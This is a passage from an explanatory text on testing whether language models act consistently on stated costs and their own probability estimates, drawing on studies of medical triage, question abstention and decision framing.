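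For the probability prompts, the simulation's predicted reductions did not track the actual ones when it changed only the probabilities. They matched well only when it changed the costs too. If the true probability had corrected the model's belief and left its costs alone, changing the probabilities would have been enough. Supplying a probability therefore also changed the implied costs, and the models acted as if deferral had become more costly.

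This can happen when a model defers on every patient. Its fitted deferral cost is close to zero, so the simulated agent also defers on every patient, whatever the probabilities, and the predicted reduction is zero. If the real model starts making diagnoses once the prompt contains a probability, its total cost may change a lot, in a way that could not be predicted from the baseline costs.

Supplying the model's own earlier estimate also changed the implied costs, so better information can't fully explain the shift. Perhaps a number in the prompt makes a model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it can decide. Whatever the cause, a tester who states the probabilities to get cleaner estimates may measure costs that the system doesn't apply when it judges the evidence itself.

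The negative sign of the −0.26 correlation is less important. Its reported p-value is 0.01, but each model-task pair appears in the data several times, once for each set of benchmark costs. These points are not independent, so the evidence for a negative correlation is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### How sensitive the estimates were to the probabilities

The fitted costs depend on the elicited probabilities, so Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis with altered probabilities. They averaged five reports, and they also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise changed the probabilities by about 10% on average and the median baseline ratios by at most 2.5%.

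In another check, the researchers stated the costs in the prompt that asked for the probability. The inferred ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs typically changed by 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models and by 0.59 for Llama 4 Scout. Probabilities from this prompt also did worse on the sufficiency test for every model except Llama 4 Scout, so the researchers used the question without costs for their main results.

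These checks cover a narrow range of errors. The added noise was only about half as large as the models' own variation between repeated answers. A model that almost always defers will have a stable deferral cost near zero under nearly any set of probabilities, so stability in that case is little evidence of the quality of its reported probabilities. Neither averaging nor added noise can detect a model that consistently reports half the probability it believes, the error that more than doubled the cost ratio in the screening example.

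## Testing the response to a costlier false negative

When a missed disease becomes more costly, the tester can use choice shares to check the direction of the system's response, as she did for probability. She can also measure the size of the response by comparing the cost ratio stated in the prompt with the ratio that the system's choices imply.

### Plotting recovered ratios against stated ones

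After eliciting each patient's probability of disease, the tester asks for decisions on the same patients under several stated cost ratios. For each stated ratio she fits an implied one, using the same elicited probabilities every time. Finally, she plots the recovered ratios against the stated ones on logarithmic scales and fits a straight line:

$$\log r_{\text{recovered}} = a + b\,\log r_{\text{stated}}$$

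On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so ratios of 1:10 and 10:1 lie equally far from 1:1. The slope $b$ measures how strongly the system responds. It is 1 if a tenfold rise in the stated ratio produces a tenfold rise in the recovered one, 0 if there is no response, and negative if the system responds in the wrong direction. The offset $a$ is the height of the line at a stated ratio of 1. A system that does exactly what the prompt specifies has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0.

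Here is an invented system with a weak response:

| Stated ratio | Threshold it implies | Recovered ratio | Threshold the system uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 6 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 12 | 0.077 |

The recovered ratio doubles each time the stated ratio rises tenfold, so the slope is $\log_{10} 2$, or 0.30. This is the right direction, but a hundredfold increase in the stated ratio raises the recovered ratio only fourfold. For a patient with a 5% chance of disease at a stated ratio of 100, the expected cost is 5 for holding back and 0.95 for testing. The system still holds back, because its threshold for testing is 7.7%.

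The line also shows why testing one stated ratio is not enough. It crosses the line of perfect agreement at a ratio of about 4.8, so a tester who tried only a ratio of 5 would recover 4.9 and might conclude that the system follows stated costs almost perfectly. By contrast, a system with recovered ratios of 3, 30 and 300 would look wrong at every point, although it responds fully to changes in the stated ratio and is always three times as cautious as the prompt requires.

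The stated ratios should be far apart. If each recovered ratio has an independent error of about 12%, the standard error of the slope is 0.035 with stated ratios of 1, 10 and 100. With ratios of 4, 5 and 6 it is about 0.40, so the test could barely distinguish a full response from none.

Measuring the response to an extreme ratio requires some patients with probabilities low enough that a maximiser would leave them untested. If the lowest elicited probability is 0.05, a strict maximiser tests every patient at a stated ratio of 100. Its choices then show only that the ratio it acts on is at least 19, so the tester shouldn't enter 19 in the fit as an estimate.

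Some errors in the elicited probabilities are harmless here. If the odds the system acts on are always twice the odds it reports, every recovered ratio doubles, which changes only the offset. Reports that are less extreme than the system's real beliefs are a bigger problem. Suppose the system always reports the square root of the odds it believes, so it reports 1 to 10 when it believes 1 to 100. Even if it follows a stated ratio of 100 perfectly, the tester recovers a ratio of 10, and the slope is 0.5.

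Because the patients are the same at every ratio, the tester can also compare the system's decisions for each patient. A strict maximiser with fixed beliefs that tests a patient at a ratio of 4 must test the same patient at 9. Reversals can cancel out in the totals, so she should count them and compare the result with the number expected from variation between repeated runs.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

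The triage study by Yamin and colleagues applied this procedure to a real failure. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 960 variants of patient descriptions written by clinicians. For each one, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. It recommended the 24-to-48-hour option in 33 of the 64 variants that were clear emergencies.

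Those 64 variants covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health missed 28 of 32 severe asthma attacks but 5 of 32 cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it missed none of 128. The overall catch rate of 48% therefore reflects performance on one asthma scenario more than on emergencies in general.

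ChatGPT Health might have failed to detect the danger, or it might have detected it but set too high a threshold for referral. Yamin and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations using the same descriptions. Their main analysis included 576 variants (the 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies) and left out 384 in which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department.

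### The curve of catches against false alarms

Suppose a model gives four emergencies probabilities of 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.12. It gives three non-emergencies probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, and seven others 0.10 or less. Each cost ratio sets a threshold, and each threshold gives a catch rate and a false-alarm rate:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Emergencies referred | Non-emergencies referred |
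|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 8 | 0.11 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it measures how well the model ranks patients. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Here the model does so in 34 of 40 pairs, so the area is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

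If a new cost ratio moves the model's decisions from one point on the curve to another, the model is using the same ranking with a different threshold, as it should when only the costs change. If the decisions fall below the curve, no single threshold on the model's probabilities produces them, so they are inconsistent with a strict maximiser that uses the probabilities it reports. This happens, for example, if the model refers two of the four emergencies and two of the ten non-emergencies, when a threshold on its own probabilities would have caught three emergencies with the same number of false alarms. A noisy maximiser can also fall below the curve, because it sometimes refers one patient but not another whose probability of an emergency is higher.

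The tester needs the plot of recovered against stated ratios as well as the curve, because a position on the curve doesn't determine the cost ratio. If the model halved every probability, the ranking and the curve would stay the same, but each point would correspond to a different ratio.

### What stating the costs changed in triage

ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, so Yamin and colleagues compared its published decisions with the curve for that model. They also drew curves for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all with high reasoning effort. The areas under the curves were between 0.95 and 0.99, so all four models ranked these patients very well. But ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. With no costs stated, the models from the other families caught 94 to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%.

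When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. In an expanded analysis of 1,248 variants that counted the uncertain cases as emergencies, the share rose by roughly 30% and unnecessary referrals rose only marginally. They conclude that an implicit preference against over-referral explains much of the missed care.

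False alarms did not increase, which complicates this conclusion, because a lower threshold normally produces more of them, as in the table above. Part of the curve may be vertical, because the emergencies are variants of so few descriptions that a small change in the threshold can catch many of them at once. Alternatively, the model may have started below the curve and moved up to it, which would also have made it more consistent with its own probabilities.

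Other wording in the prompt could have caused such an improvement. In the version with costs, the model was also told that it had training in decision analysis and should minimise expected cost. The version without costs omitted this instruction, so comparing the two mixes the effect of the ratio with that of the instruction. Comparing stated ratios of 1 and 10 avoids the problem, because both prompts contain the instruction.

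When no costs were stated, the cost ratios recovered from the models' choices implied a moderate to strong priority on avoiding missed emergencies. But a model with that priority can still miss many emergencies if its probabilities are too low. For instance, if it gives a severe asthma attack a probability of 0.12, it will not refer the patient even at a cost ratio of 5, where the threshold is 0.167. The researchers found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a low catch rate may reflect low probabilities as well as the costs.

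Yamin and colleagues add two caveats. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's curve allows at the same false-alarm rate, so a different threshold cannot explain the whole gap. They suggest that the product may not have acted on one consistent set of costs. They also could not reproduce the product, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact configuration. GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with the published ones more than any other model's did, but that is only indirect evidence that it can stand in for the product. The answer formats also differed, since ChatGPT Health chose among four levels of urgency while the models answered yes or no. A model that would refer a patient when limited to yes or no might well choose the 24-to-48-hour option if it were available.

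### How closely the models followed the ratios

Yamin and colleagues used all 1,248 variants for the plot of recovered against stated ratios, because this analysis compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and doesn't require knowing who was really sick. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each, with seven stated ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
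|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | close to the stated ratio across most of the range |
| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | close to the stated ratio |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models without reasoning | almost none |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all settings | right direction, but weaker than stated, especially at the extremes |

The line's slope was near 1 for the first two groups, near 0 for the third, and in between for the Claude models. The smallest models without reasoning also had a high offset, because they acted as though missed emergencies were very costly whatever the prompt stated. A tester who tried only a high ratio could have mistaken this constant caution for a response to the prompt.

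The Claude models may have given the stated costs full weight even though their response looks weaker on this plot. This would happen if they report less extreme probabilities than the ones they act on, as in the invented example with a slope of 0.5. Differences in how the models report probabilities could therefore explain some of the differences in slope.

Each model's decisions generally agreed with its recovered threshold 80 to 100% of the time. As with the consistency score in the diagnosis tasks, a model that refers almost everybody can do well on this check without responding to the probabilities.

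A hospital could apply a threshold to the model's probabilities instead of relying on its response to the prompt. Yamin and colleagues chose each model's threshold to minimise the total cost of errors in cases that physicians had already reviewed. In the fourteen-patient example, the usual formula at a cost ratio of 5 gives a threshold of 0.167, which misses one emergency and causes three false alarms, for a total cost of 8. A threshold of 0.11 catches all four emergencies, for a total cost of 3. That threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 8, but the hospital's own ratio is still 5. The lower threshold compensates for the model's low estimate for one of the emergencies. Fourteen patients are far too few to set a real threshold, and a hospital would have to repeat the exercise if its patients or the model changed.

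### Stated costs in question answering

The strong responses in triage don't carry over to every task. Two studies varied the cost of a wrong answer when a model could answer or abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models with a rule that awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. Answering is better if the probability of being correct exceeds $t$. A wrong answer loses $t$ points compared with abstaining, while abstaining on a question the model would have got right loses $1-t$. The ratio of these costs is $t/(1-t)$, which rises from 1 at $t=0.5$ to 9 at $t=0.9$.

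That ninefold increase should have made the models abstain more, but their average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" had a far larger effect, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at $t=0.75$. With this instruction in the prompt, the same increase in $t$ lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. Abstention had little room to rise by then, but four other models with abstention rates between 38% and 66% hardly responded either.

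Moon also looked for reversals on individual questions. Without the added line, models made sets of decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one, on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, depending on the model. In an earlier case study that Moon cites, four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the flat response may be specific to smaller models.

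But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that larger models' decisions also barely changed with the penalty for a wrong answer, even when it was up to 100 times the reward for a correct one. On a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini, one of the ten models tested, made the best decision for its own stated confidence only 26% of the time. The same model followed stated ratios closely in triage when it used reasoning.

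Several differences between the tasks could explain this. Referring a patient and not referring one are both ordinary answers to a medical question, whereas abstaining goes against a habit of answering that training may have reinforced. The triage prompt also told the model to minimise expected cost, though general instructions like this aren't always enough. In the question-answering study, telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

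### People also respond too weakly to payoffs

Psychologists have run similar tests on people for decades, using signal detection theory. In a typical experiment, a person receives noisy evidence about which of two stimuli is present and reports one of them if the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. With equally likely stimuli and equal payoffs, the best criterion is 0, midway between the two. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the best criterion for other cases as

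$$c_{\text{opt}} = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

where $d'$ measures how well the person can tell the stimuli apart. When the stimuli are equally likely, $\beta$ is the ratio of their payoffs. The formula also works in reverse, so a person's actual criterion reveals the payoff ratio they act on. If that person has no bias under equal payoffs, dividing their actual criterion by the best one gives the slope of recovered against stated ratios.

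Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. The best criterion was −0.4. The average among people without anxiety or low mood was −0.13, which corresponds to a payoff ratio of about 1.6 and a slope of about 0.33. The average in the group with symptoms was 0.05, slightly in the wrong direction.

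Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found much the same with 319 participants, who judged which of two squares contained more dots. When one side paid three times as much as the other, the median criteria were between 0.19 and 0.30 in size, while the best ones were between 0.67 and 0.74. People shifted about 30 to 40% as far as they should have. When the researchers instead told participants that one side was three times as likely to be correct, which should have the same effect, participants shifted about 70 to 80% of the way.

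Researchers usually call such weak shifts *conservatism*. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes several possible causes, including misjudging how common each stimulus is, what the payoffs are, or how similar the stimuli are. People may also have little to gain from a larger shift. For a person whose best criterion is 0.70 when one side pays three times as much, a criterion of 0.23 still earns about 97.5% of the maximum expected reward.

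A slope of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that a system ignores costs altogether, since many people would have a similar slope. But a weak response does much more harm when one error is far worse than the other, as with the patient who has a 5% chance of disease at a cost ratio of 100.

### Whether stated stakes are real to the system

People in these experiments receive real money, but a language model that reads "a missed emergency costs 10" loses nothing when it misses one. One might therefore object that its response shows only how it handles numbers in a prompt.

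An experiment in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* supports this worry. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving a certain number of lives. The researchers drew the outcomes from the top or bottom third of the model's ranking, which they had inferred from its earlier choices. A panel of language models then compared the texts without seeing the incentives.

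| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A share of 50% means no effect. The preferred outcomes didn't clearly improve the writing for any model on any task. Even a prompt with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did no better than one with nothing at stake.

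In an online discussion of the experiment, one reader suggested that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. One of the researchers replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion. The worse writing shows that the models took in the text about the outcome, but not that they believed it. A model trained not to help with biological weapons, for example, could write a worse proposal even if the scenario was obviously fake.

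Another reader wondered whether the models were already writing as well as they could, but the effect of the effort instruction makes that unlikely. A third cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' reports of how motivated they are by a task with their choices, effort and performance. The researcher answered that those reports concern the task and may just be predictions of how well the model will do. In the writing experiment, the task stayed the same and only the outcome changed.

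The experiment is consistent with the triage results because the stakes play different roles in the two studies. In triage, the stated costs determine which answer is correct. The best essay in the writing competition is the same whatever the sponsor funds, so the outcome can matter only as a reason to try harder. A model can therefore follow stated costs very accurately without caring about them.

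A slope of 1 with no offset is in fact what one would expect from a system whose own costs play no part in the decision. A system that did care about missed disease might compromise between its own cost ratio and the stated one. If it gives the stated ratio a weight of $b$ on the logarithmic scale, the result is

$$\log r_{\text{recovered}} = b\,\log r_{\text{stated}} + (1-b)\,\log r_{\text{own}}$$

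This is a straight line with slope $b$. The system with recovered ratios of 3, 6 and 12 fits it exactly if its own ratio is about 4.8, where its line crosses the line of perfect agreement. The tester can check this by recovering the ratio from a prompt that states no costs. A result near 4.8 would support a compromise, while 0.5 or 50 would count against it. However, a system that partly ignores the stated number and falls back on a habit would produce the same line, so even a good match would not show that the system cares.

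Whether the difference matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A hospital that will always state its own cost ratio mainly needs a system that follows it. A slope of 1 is little help in predicting what the system will do when nobody specifies the costs, because it measures how the system responds to stated costs.

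## Finding out why a response fails: beliefs, costs or wording

A system that makes the wrong choice after the stakes change may have changed its estimate of the probability of disease, kept that estimate but misapplied the costs, or reacted to the wording of the prompt. The tester can't tell which happened from the choice alone, so she also has to collect the system's probability estimates and present the same problem in more than one way.

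### One patient and three kinds of error

Suppose three systems each estimate a patient's probability of disease at 0.15 when the prompt doesn't mention costs. The tester then raises the stated cost ratio from 2 to 4, which lowers the threshold for ordering the test from 0.33 to 0.20. Since 0.15 is below both thresholds, the systems shouldn't order the test at either ratio, but all three order it when the ratio is 4.

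The tester asks each system to state a probability along with its decision. She also presents the problem with a ratio of 4 as a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability that the patient is sick is 0.15, the bet loses 0.25 points on average, so a system that maximises expected points should decline it.

| Source of the error | Probability without costs | Probability beside the decision | Choice with stated costs | Choice with the bet |
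|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct) | 0.15 | 0.15 | hold back | decline |
| Belief moved | 0.15 | 0.25 | test | accept |
| Costs misapplied | 0.15 | 0.15 | test | accept |
| Wording | 0.15 | 0.15 | test | decline |

If the belief moved to 0.25, ordering the test is right, so the choice fits the new belief. If the system misapplied the costs, the belief is stable but the choice contradicts it. For example, a system that always acted on twice the stated cost ratio would use a threshold of 0.20 at a stated ratio of 2 and not order the test, but at a stated ratio of 4 it would use 0.11 and order it. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that kept answering despite heavy penalties are an extreme example of misapplied costs.

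If the wording causes the failure, the system's choice changes between two descriptions of the same problem. But wording can also affect the choice by changing the system's belief. For example, a system might state a probability of 0.25 when the prompt mentions false negatives and 0.15 when it offers a bet. The tester should therefore compare choices across wordings first, and then check the probabilities the system states under each one.

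Two errors can also cancel out. A system that states a probability of 0.25 at a cost ratio of 4 and then holds back has made the right choice for this patient, even though it wrongly changed its probability estimate and acted against the new one. A score based only on correct choices would miss both errors.

The stated probability may also have changed because the system first decided to order the test and then gave a probability to match. Researchers can try to avoid this problem by reading beliefs from a model's internal activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decoded beliefs this way and measured how much less expected value the chosen action had than the best action under those beliefs. This loss fell after the models reasoned, for example from 0.467 to 0.268 in one subset of decisions. Some of the mismatch between belief and action is therefore present even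 when nobody asks the model to state a probability.

### Eight wordings of one decision

Yamin and colleagues designed the benchmark in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* to distinguish cases where a model's beliefs changed from cases where it misapplied the costs. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and phishing websites, and rewrote each row of data as prose. They used five pairs of costs, with ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5 and 10, so in some problems the false alarm is the worse error.

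The eight framings fall into four classes. This is how each class would present a problem with a threshold of 0.20:

| Class | Framings | Payoffs at a threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | intervention, insurance | pay 100 to avoid a loss of 500 if the event occurs |
| Hedge or offset | bet, trading contract | risk 100 for a net gain of 400 if the event occurs |
| Sure or contingent payoff | flat fee or contingency fee, selling now or holding out | take 100 for certain, or 500 only if the event occurs |
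| Abstract ratio | relative costs of errors, relative rewards | a miss costs 4 times as much as a false alarm |

The prompt never states the threshold, and the amounts can be misleading. Paying 100 to avoid a loss of 500 means a cost ratio of 4, because the system spends the 100 whether or not the event occurs. A system that divides 500 by 100 gets a ratio of 5 and a threshold of 0.167. It will then choose wrongly whenever its belief is between 0.167 and 0.20, but only in wordings that give amounts like these.

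### Measuring a moved belief

The *belief distortion error* is the average absolute difference between a model's reference belief and the probability it gives with its decision. The reference belief is the average of five answers to a prompt with the same evidence but no actions or payoffs. If the reference belief is 0.15 and the model gives 0.25 with its decision, the error for that prompt is 0.10.

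Even a model with perfectly stable beliefs has a positive error, because its answers vary from run to run. Yamin and colleagues calculated how large this error would be from sampling noise alone. Let $\sigma_C$ be the standard deviation of probabilities stated beside a decision, and $\sigma_A$ that of single answers to the prompt without payoffs. Averaging five of those answers divides their variance by five. The difference between the two beliefs then has a variance of $\sigma_C^2+\sigma_A^2/5$. The average absolute value of a bell-shaped error centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. This gives the *noise floor*:

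$$\text{floor} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\tfrac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is 0.087. A measured error of 0.10 would then be only slightly more than noise.

To express how far an error exceeds the floor, the researchers subtract squares, because independent sources of variation add as squares:

$$\text{excess} = \sqrt{\max(\text{error}^2-\text{floor}^2,\,0)}$$

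With a floor of 0.087, a measured error of 0.10 gives an excess of 0.05, and an error of 0.20 gives an excess of 0.18. Yamin and colleagues warn that this excess does not equal the true distortion. For example, if payoffs raised every belief by 0.10, the measured error would average 0.12 and the excess would be only 0.084.

The measure also ignores whether beliefs rise or fall. If half of a model's beliefs rise by 0.20 when payoffs appear and half fall by 0.20, the error is the same as if they all rose by 0.20. The comparison is with a prompt that has no payoffs, so a model whose beliefs shift whenever a prompt mentions a decision will have a high error even if the size of the stakes makes no difference. A tester can check whether beliefs follow the stakes by keeping the sign of each change and comparing the probabilities stated at different cost ratios.

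### Checking the choice against the belief beside it

The *belief-conditional decision error* is the share of decisions that contradict the probability given in the same answer. Suppose a system orders the test at a cost ratio of 4. If it stated a probability of 0.25, the decision is not an error on this measure, even if its reference belief was 0.15. The decision would be an error if it had stated 0.15. The measure therefore isolates how the system applies the costs from any change in its beliefs.

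Yamin and colleagues tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. The table shows how they did before any extra training:

| Prompt | Decisions that contradict the stated belief | Belief distortion beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | between a quarter and a half | 0.16–0.24 |
| Written reasoning, three stronger models | 5–8% | 0.10–0.27 across all six models |
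| Written reasoning, three weaker models | 15–50% | as above |

The ranges for the weaker models and for belief distortion also include results from a version of the reasoning prompt with worked examples. A system that chose at random would contradict its stated belief half the time, so the worst results with short answers are no better than guessing. With short answers, larger models hardly did better than smaller ones.

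The belief shifts are large enough to change many decisions. If a model's probability for a patient rises from 0.10 to 0.30, acting becomes the better option at every cost ratio between 2.33 and 9, although nothing about the patient has changed. All six models still shifted their beliefs by at least 0.10 when they reasoned in writing. A tester who checked only whether each decision matched the belief stated with it would have thought the three stronger models were nearly coherent.

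A system can score perfectly on both measures and still be useless. If it states a probability of 0.50 for every patient and applies the costs correctly, its beliefs never change and its decisions always fit them. It would also pass the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues accept that their measures establish coherence, not accuracy, so the tester also needs to compare the stated probabilities with true outcomes.

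### Supplying the probability

If a system orders the test for a patient whose probability it puts at 0.15, it may have misapplied the costs, or it may have used a different belief when it chose. To find out which, the tester can state the probability in the prompt and leave out the evidence. A system that misapplies costs should still make mistakes, while one that had acted on another belief should now choose correctly.

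Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment with GPT-5.5. Their main prompts listed earlier samples, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new sample. They used costs that gave nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared three ways of asking for the decision and measured how often the decision was best given the model's reported belief.

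| How the model received its reported belief | Without reasoning | With medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (separate conversations) | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| Earlier in the same conversation, with the evidence | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| In the prompt, without the evidence | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, the few mismatches almost disappeared once the prompt gave the model the probability. Sun and colleagues infer that the model had mainly been choosing based on beliefs that differed from the ones it reported. Without reasoning, about one decision in eight was still wrong when the prompt contained only a probability and two costs. This suggests that the model had difficulty with the costs, though the researchers note that it may not have fully adopted the probability it received.

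They also knew the true probability for every sample, so they could divide the cost of a bad decision into two parts. The *belief loss* is the expected cost of the choice implied by the model's stated belief, minus the expected cost of the best choice. The *optimisation residual* is the expected cost of the model's actual choice, minus the expected cost of the choice implied by its stated belief.

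Suppose the patient's true probability of disease is 0.15 and the cost ratio is 4, so ordering the test costs 0.25 more than holding back. A system that states 0.25 and orders the test has a belief loss of 0.25 and a residual of zero. One that states 0.15 and orders the test has a belief loss of zero and a residual of 0.25. A system that states 0.25 but holds back has a belief loss of 0.25 and a residual of −0.25. These add up to zero, but the negative residual shows that two errors cancelled out.

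In simple problems with at most one feature, several reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no errors. With five features, most of the loss for models with reasoning came from beliefs. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning, more of the loss came from the residual. Turning on reasoning for GPT-5.4 Mini cut its average residual from 0.043 of the largest possible loss to zero, while its belief loss rose from 0.014 to 0.029.

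Part of this belief loss may come from a reasonable interpretation of the data. In the true model, only the number of active features mattered, but the prompt did not include this information. A reader could just as reasonably estimate the probability from earlier samples with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the losses using that estimate, the average total loss in the five-feature problems fell by 25%, and the loss for GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero. Before attributing a loss to the system's beliefs, a tester therefore has to be sure that the evidence supports only one probability.

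### What fine-tuning repaired

Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the six small models (trained them further on a set of examples) to keep their beliefs and apply the costs to those beliefs. The target answer for each prompt combined the model's own reference belief with the best action under that belief, so the training never corrected the belief. One version of the training used short answers, and another used written reasoning that ended in an expected-cost calculation.

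To find out what the models had learned, the researchers kept five subjects out of the training, including heart disease and wildfires. They also trained each model eight times, leaving out two framings each time. In four runs, the two framings made up a whole class, such as the bet and the trading contract. In the other four, they came from different classes, so the training still included a similar framing for each.

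Training on short answers reduced the decision error for every model in every group of test problems. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, where the error was within 0.03 of the error on familiar subjects for five models and lower for the sixth. It carried over less well to new payoff structures. When training left out a whole class of framings, the models trained on short answers still contradicted their own beliefs in 16 to 43% of decisions on that class.

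Training on written reasoning worked best on familiar framings, where the three stronger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases. But on classes of framings absent from the training, Gemma 4 E4B and the two larger Qwen models did worse than they had before training, when the prompt simply asked them to reason. The training examples used a fixed form of the calculation for each framing, so these models may have learned several specific calculations instead of the general rule.

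Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. Short-answer training reduced the distortion from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12. New framings raised it by at most 0.02, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. Testers of a system trained on such problems should therefore use new payoff structures to check how it applies costs, and new subjects to check whether its beliefs are stable.

Making a model's stated beliefs more accurate does not necessarily improve its decisions. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to report more accurate probabilities, which reduced its belief loss on the five-feature problems by 0.051. Its total loss hardly changed when they asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. When they rewarded only good decisions, the total loss fell by 0.075 and the belief loss stayed the same. They suggest that a model trained this way may learn to go straight from the evidence to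 the decision without forming a belief it can report. The probabilities such a model stated would not explain its choices, even if it chose well.

### When the prompt leaves out a cost

A system can seem to apply the stated costs while using its own. One way to check is to remove one of the stated costs. If the prompt gives the cost of a missed disease but not that of a needless test, the formula gives no threshold, so a system that relies on the prompt should report that it cannot settle the decision.

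For this test, Yamin and colleagues replaced each missing cost with one of their length-matched irrelevant sentences. In one example, an academic adviser considers a 27-year-old student who failed every course in both semesters. The prompt includes the fact that holding back costs 1,000 more than intervening if the student drops out, but it has the time an intervention takes in place of the cost of an unnecessary one. The model had to state a probability and then choose whether the false-positive cost, the false-negative cost, both or neither was missing. It was to make a decision only if it chose "neither".

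With short answers, the untrained models chose the right description in only 11 to 43% of cases. Half of the problems were complete, so a model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. The untrained models scored lower, so they must have reported gaps in complete problems as well as overlooking real ones. Asking for written reasoning or adding a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%.

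After fine-tuning on short answers, five of the six models identified the right description at least 93% of the time, and the smallest Gemma model did so 85% of the time. They still misapplied the costs in 12 to 27% of the complete problems. Yamin and colleagues then combined two fine-tuned versions of each model. The first checked whether a cost was missing and passed the complete problems to the second, which had learned only to make decisions. Counting both the description and the decision, this combination was right in 88 to 99% of cases for five of the models. Separating the tasks helped because models that did both in one answer were worse at the decision.

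Whether refusing to decide is the best response depends on what the system may assume. If it puts the student's probability of dropping out at 0.90, intervening is better unless an unnecessary intervention costs more than 9,000. An adviser who knows roughly what an hour of student support costs would intervene. The four-way question makes the intended answer clear, but a good assistant might reply that it would intervene unless an unnecessary intervention cost more than 9,000. A tester should accept this answer because it states exactly how the decision depends on the missing number.

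Choosing from a menu is also easier than noticing a gap without help. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a model may recognise that a question lacks essential information, yet keep reasoning and give a definite answer. A system that identifies the missing cost when a menu offers that option may still order the kidney test when asked only for a decision. The tester should therefore include some prompts without the menu.

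### Wording and chance

Wording can have a large effect on choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which their own interests conflicted with a group's. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of answers to one description and 68.8% to the other.

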